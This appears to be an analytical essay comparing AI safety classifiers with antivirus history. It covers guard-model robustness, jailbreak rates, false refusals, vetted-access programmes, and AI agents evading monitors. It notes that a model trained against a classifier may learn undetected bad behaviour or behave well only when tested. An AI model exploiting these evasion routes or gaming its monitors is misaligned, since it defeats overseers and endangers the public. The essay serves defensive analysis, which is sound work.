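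False alarms also rose. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless company emails in the Enron dataset when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. The malware study by Dambra and colleagues had left open whether false alarms would rise.

Fomin suspected that classifiers learn to recognise datasets, much as malware classifiers learn to recognise packers. Some datasets contain only malicious prompts, so anything that identifies the dataset also gives the right answer. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to identify datasets hardly changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Seven standard remedies improved accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

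### Publicly available guard models

Many developers download a ready-made classifier, often called a guard model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in its training data.

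The comparison isn't entirely fair. About 600 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that lets too much through would score better on the public prompts even if it had seen none of them. Many of the new prompts also presented harmful requests as business or research, and such requests may be hard to judge even when they are familiar. Still, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points, so guards differ in how well they handle new prompts. However, that model sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict.

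*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme drop. A widely used detector, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 unfamiliar prompts. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but it may have more to do with a mismatch between the detector and the test. The detector looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that an AI system reads, while the 200 prompts come from a collection of plainly worded requests, half of them harmful. Fomin found that the detector also caught none of the plainly harmful requests in other datasets.

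Some detectors handle unfamiliar attacks almost perfectly. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to make a model reveal the hidden instructions its developer gave it. There were four families of attack, and the detector was trained on three at a time and tested on the fourth. It caught between 99.9% and 100% of the attacks from the family left out of training and raised no false alarms.

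The narrow task probably explains much of this success. All four families serve the same goal, so their attacks are likely to have a good deal in common. Each test also included only about 1,000 harmless prompts, and finding no false alarms among 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

### Why one kind of unfamiliar attack is harder than another

A safeguard that resists one attack may be weak against another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares two automated attacks on the same safeguards. The first got past a guard model in 3% of attempts and the second in about 19%, although the first typically made 30 times as many tries. Against a different safeguard, a prompt that encourages the model to refuse, the first attack succeeded 75% of the time and the second 7%. A company that tested with only one of these attacks could easily choose the wrong safeguard.

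Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the share of attacks missed by an ordinary probe, the researchers' preferred new design, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they asked to judge each prompt.

| Type of attack | In the probes' training data? | Ordinary probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
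|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | Yes | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | Yes | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | No | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Automated red-teaming | No | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both probes missed fewer of the published jailbreaks than of the plain short requests they were trained to detect, perhaps because the disguises made the prompts look more suspicious. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not reliably predict how hard an attack is to catch.

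The ordinary probe missed most attacks in the very long prompts because it combines evidence from the whole text, and a short harmful passage has little effect on the total. Adding long prompts to the training data cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The new probe looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, and it missed only 3.0% without training on any long prompts. In this case, a better design could make up for most of the lack of long training examples.

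The same redesign barely helped against automated red-teaming. The language model did better against it, but it also wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 6.7% for the new probe, and cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Using a language model only for the prompts for which the probe's result was inconclusive, about 8% of them, gave fewer errors overall than using either alone, though Kramár and colleagues caution that the uncertainty is large.

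### False refusals in ordinary use

Few people who use an AI system want help with a weapon, so most refusals can be mistakes even when the refusal rate is very low. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The system flagged 0.05% of requests.

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and that the system catches 95% of harmful requests. A million requests would then include ten harmful ones, and the system would catch 9.5 of them on average. The other 490.5 of the 500 flagged requests would be harmless, so precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, would be 1.9%. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful and the system still flagged 500, precision would be 19%.

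At a precision of 1.9%, people could not investigate every alarm on a service with hundreds of millions of requests a day. By the rule for automatic blocking, refusing automatically is still worthwhile if a missed harmful request does more than about 52 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A request for help with a chemical weapon would easily meet that condition if a wrongful refusal delays somebody by a few minutes.

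A company can also learn almost nothing from the refusal rate about whether its classifier is working. If a new jailbreak let all ten harmful requests through, refusals would fall from 500 per million to 490.5, a change of about 2% that could easily go unnoticed among normal fluctuations in traffic.

Some users also get far more false refusals than others, which the average doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals for harmless chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations. The new probe that Kramár and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

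Anthropic has accepted more false refusals to catch more attacks. In its announcement on redeploying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic admits that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. It therefore sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In its description of the model's jailbreak framework, Anthropic explains that it can adjust the margin, and that a larger one gives more assurance but causes more false alarms.

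When a classifier flags a biology question, Fable 5 can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, though still annoying for a biologist who wanted the better model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced these switches by about 85% in testing. That drop doesn't by itself show whether the classifiers still catch as many harmful requests as before.

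The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar compromise. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than those of Fable 5 at launch, but were still more likely to block a request than those of Claude Opus 5. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. That is more reassuring if people searched hard and tried varied attacks, because it took 695,000 attempts to find 13 high-risk jailbreaks of the earlier Constitutional Classifiers.

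## Where AI safety classifiers resemble antivirus and where they differ

Companies have used safety classifiers for only a few years, while antivirus has a record of almost forty. The part of that record about signatures is the least relevant to classifiers, because changing one byte defeats a file hash, but changing one word rarely gets a request past a classifier. Learned malware detectors are a closer match because, like safety classifiers, they generalise from examples and sometimes pick up the wrong features.

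### What the two have in common

Safety classifiers and learned malware detectors both depend on examples of attacks that somebody has already caught or imagined. The malware detectors learn features that only correlate with malice, and their test scores are too high when the test items resemble the training items. Fomin found a similar overestimate for prompt classifiers by testing them on datasets left out of training. The antivirus record is therefore useful for understanding how a test can mislead, but it doesn't reliably predict how much worse a given classifier will do on unfamiliar attacks, because the drop varied widely in both fields.

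Antivirus companies receive malware samples by the million, but makers of safety classifiers see few real attempts to get help with a biological weapon. CNN's Deidre McPhillips reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 distinct research efforts that might be cause for concern. That is far too few to train a classifier on, so a company has to write most of its harmful examples itself. Behavioural malware detectors trained in sandboxes did badly on real computers, and classifiers trained on invented requests may have a similar weakness. It would be hard to measure with so few real cases.

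Attackers in both fields can keep trying, which makes average scores misleading. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) describes a system that accepts one-kilobyte inputs. There are about 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs, and 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the system misbehave. The system would get a perfect score on a test of random inputs, because even a billion a second would not turn up a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the system might find one.

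Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 before its June 2026 launch show how much the result depends on the attacker. Anthropic reports that in one partner's test, the model complied with no harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

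Harmful requests and malicious files are both rare, so most alarms can be false in either field. But a false alarm can do more harm in antivirus. Deleting the wrong file can disable a computer, so vendors keep false alarms extremely rare. A false alarm from Fable 5's classifiers only moved the user to a weaker model, so Anthropic could launch with classifiers that triggered in up to 5% of sessions and diverted most biology and chemistry requests. Some of those alarms were presumably correct. Still, antivirus miss rates come from products tuned to avoid false alarms, so they probably overstate how much classifiers tuned like these would miss.

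### What a provider gains by hosting its model

An attacker can buy an antivirus product and test malware against it in private, and a service called Scan4You sold such tests in bulk. A hosted model runs only on the provider's computers, so an attacker has to send every attempt to the defender. This is the most important difference between the two fields, and it means the antivirus record underestimates how well classifiers can protect hosted models.

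Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests, such as mosaic prompts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

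Closing accounts helps only if attackers can't easily open new ones. Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 53,000 attempts, roughly the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk jailbreaks of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of ending the account, the attacker still needs about 53,000 attempts on average, but also about 530 accounts. In general, an attacker needs roughly 1 + c/p accounts, where p is the small chance that an attempt succeeds and c is the chance that a failed one ends the account. Getting 530 accounts is easy if each requires only an email address, but very hard if each requires a different passport. McPhillips reports that some users in Anthropic's biology cases had got around its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

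An AI provider, like an antivirus company, can also receive an attack without noticing it. F-Secure held copies of Flame for two years before anyone examined them. A successful jailbreak may not trigger an alert, so the provider has to find it in the logs or hear about it elsewhere. If the provider learns of a jailbreak after three months but keeps only 30 days of logs, it can't work out who used it first. Bilge and Dumitras could trace long-hidden attacks only because Symantec's records went back years.

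Hosting also lets a provider update its classifier for every customer at once. This has only a limited advantage over antivirus in speed, because antivirus updates are frequent too, and much of the detection lag came from the time it took to find new malware. Hosting helps more when an update is faulty, because the provider can undo it centrally. After McAfee's faulty update in 2010, technicians had to repair PCs one by one.

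A provider can even withdraw a model, unless people have already downloaded it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Every legitimate user lost access for almost three weeks, until Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern, according to a company statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted.

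### What changes when people can download the model

People install antivirus to protect themselves, so they want it to work, whereas a safety classifier protects other people from the user. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave out the classifier and retrain the model to refuse less. The developer can't see attempts at misuse, close the user's account or recall the copies. Predictions based on the antivirus record are too optimistic here, because a malware author at least has to get past the victim's scanner.

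A company may also host its own product but screen it with a guard model that anyone can download. The company can still log attempts and close accounts, but an attacker can test many disguises privately on a copy of the guard and send the company only one that passed. The calculation for counter-antivirus services then applies to the guard. The company can make this harder by retraining the guard on its own data, though some disguises would probably get past both versions.

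If a downloadable model gives nearly the same help with a cyberattack as a hosted one, a strict classifier on the hosted model mostly inconveniences legitimate users. The classifier's benefit depends on how far the hosted model is ahead of downloadable ones and how long that lead lasts.

### When one success is enough

Antivirus can miss 1% of malware and still be very useful, because victims can usually recover from an infection. They restore files from a backup, and banks refund some of the stolen money. A 1% miss rate is harder to accept if helping a single person build a weapon could lead to mass deaths. Suppose 300 people seriously try to get help with such a weapon, and a classifier has a 1% chance of missing each of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one person gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

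An attacker who gets past the classifier still needs materials, equipment and skill, and usually the answers to many more questions. If 1 in 1,000 of the people who got through carried out an attack, the chance of an attack from those 300 attempts would be about 0.3%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many people an attack would kill. The antivirus record can help estimate how often a classifier will miss, but it can't be used to determine how many misses a society can tolerate.

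### Unfamiliar wording and hidden purposes

A byte signature contains no information about a program's purpose. A language model used as a classifier can often recognise a harmful purpose in new wording, so the record of signatures against new malware is too pessimistic a guide to how well classifiers will handle plainly worded requests. It is a better guide to how well they will handle disguised requests, where detection depends more on past examples.

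Better language understanding doesn't help if the request gives no sign of its purpose. As Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out, the capabilities that help a security team find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. The security team and the attacker could send the same request, and the company receiving it can answer both, block both or find out who is asking.

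### Approving users

Anthropic checks who is asking before it gives people its strongest model with fewer restrictions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but people have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of approval for security work.

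| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

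Anthropic's vetted access is the nearest AI equivalent of allowlisting, and it has similar drawbacks. Applicants must prove their identity, and organisations must show that they secure their own accounts. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of clients. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and warns that even approved users may find some permitted work blocked.

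People outside the programme are blocked more often. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the IT blogger Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes how a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and an older model took over. He went through the application process the same day. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger them.

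The wider drawback is that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its Mythos models before it had a formal process. By June 2026 it had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, the earlier programme for selected partners, helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities. That is a large benefit, but nobody knows how many more the excluded defenders would have found, or how many attacks the restrictions prevented.

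Approving a user resembles approving a software publisher. The approval covers everything the account requests within its level, so a stolen account is as useful to an attacker as Bit9's signing certificate was. Anthropic's rules partly address this risk. Under Defense Access, the keys programs use to connect must expire within seven days, and long-lived keys are banned altogether from 15 December 2026. Anthropic can also approve a narrower use, in which a company builds a defensive product on the model but its customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

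Program allowlisting is a good guide to the drawbacks of limiting a subject to approved users, but too optimistic about the protection this gives against unfamiliar disguises. A computer can check whether a program is on a list without judging what the program does. A company that restricts a whole subject, such as hacking, needs a classifier to recognise which requests belong to it, and a good enough disguise can still get an unapproved user through. Recognising the subject is easier than recognising malice, but a classifier that looks only for the subject also blocks most of the legitimate work in it.

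### When the AI system is the adversary

In all these cases the attacker is a person. Developers also use classifiers to check the actions of AI agents, in case an agent itself works against the developers' wishes. The antivirus record is a much weaker guide to this problem.

An AI agent already has permission to use its tools, so there may be no foreign program to detect. The closest parallel is an intruder who uses a computer's own administrative tools. Past examples may not help much, because a more capable model may misbehave quite differently from weaker ones. Failures may also be closely related, because if one copy of a model takes a harmful action that the classifier misses, other copies in similar situations may well do the same.

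A model can learn to evade a classifier without any intention to deceive. Yudkowsky argues that security is hard because of optimisation, meaning any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes, whether or not an enemy is behind it. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a classifier raises an alarm, the training favours good behaviour but also bad behaviour that the classifier misses. A malware seller who discards every copy that a scanner flags applies the same kind of selection on purpose.

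Developers have some advantages over malware analysts. They have the model before anyone deploys it, and they can examine its internal activity, run it as often as they like and change it. But their tests are less informative if the model can distinguish them from real use, because it might behave well only when tested. Some malware already does this by stopping when it detects a sandbox.

### Blocking attacks or removing assumptions

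Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of making a system secure. In what he calls "ordinary paranoia", a programmer imagines attacks and blocks each one. The deeper skill is to design the system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions. For example, an ordinary paranoid might protect the passwords on a computer by encrypting the password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a number easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. An attacker who reads the file still has nothing that the computer will accept as a password.

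Hiding seven keys instead of two would add almost no protection to the first design, because an attacker who has found two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Layers of classifiers can fail together in the same way, as the antivirus engines in the CloudAV study did. If 2% of disguises defeat all classifiers of that type, at least 2% will get through any number of layers.

Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI systems that might improve themselves. A developer shouldn't rely on a guess about how fast a system could improve overnight. The system should pause after a set amount of improvement until a programmer checks it. Operators should also approve each method before the system uses it, so that safety doesn't depend on somebody noticing a bad one in time. Above all, MIRI's dialogue argues that nobody should build a system that searches for something harmful and is safe only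 if it finds nothing.

By this standard, a classifier trained on known jailbreaks is mostly ordinary paranoia. The model can still produce the dangerous answer, so safety depends on the classifier recognising every way of asking for it. The nearest equivalent of the hashed password would be a model that never learned the dangerous material. Building one that is still good at advanced biology seems hard, because much of the knowledge is the same.

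One reply is that imperfect layers of defense have kept computing usable for decades. Hypponen maintained in the F-Secure column on Flame that antivirus can protect people from everyday threats such as banking trojans and email worms. In *Mickens on Security*, Schneier quotes the computer scientist James Mickens joking that your adversary is either Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, or not Mossad, and that if it isn't Mossad, a good password and some caution with email will probably be enough.

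Yudkowsky accepts part of this reply. He agrees in the dialogue that shallow defences are often worth having and that extra layers can be wise, but he insists on one main defence that is meant to hold without them. The history of computing doesn't settle whether such a defence is necessary, because ordinary computers rely on hashed passwords and strong encryption as well as on antivirus. Imperfect layers have also been enough largely because most attackers want money and most damage is repairable. Both conditions hold for AI-assisted fraud, so the reply is convincing there. Yudkowsky's case is much stronger for threats where they don't hold, such as a capable group seeking a biological weapon or an AI system that is better than its overseers at finding gaps, although he doesn't supply a working design.

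### Four predictions

If the comparison is right, the following should happen.

1. Take the next ten jailbreaks that researchers publish, with working examples, against hosted models that have safety classifiers. At least eight will stop working in their published form within 30 days, but skilled testers will get at least half of those eight working again with less than a day of changes. If most of the repairs hold, retraining a classifier protects against variants much better than updating signatures did.
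2. A classifier that its developer leaves unchanged for a year will miss at least twice the share of jailbreaks first published in that year as of jailbreaks held out at random from its training period, at the same false alarm rate. If most tests find a smaller gap, recognising a request's purpose largely makes up for missing examples.
3. When outside reviewers examine a random sample of the requests that a company's weapons classifiers block in ordinary use, they will judge fewer than half of them harmful. A higher share would mean that harmful requests are more common, or classifiers more precise, than the published figures suggest.
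4. By the end of 2028, at least one AI company will disclose that an attacker misused a restricted model through a genuine approved customer's account. If companies keep publishing misuse reports and none describes such a case, the Bit9 breach was a poor guide to the weak point of approved access.
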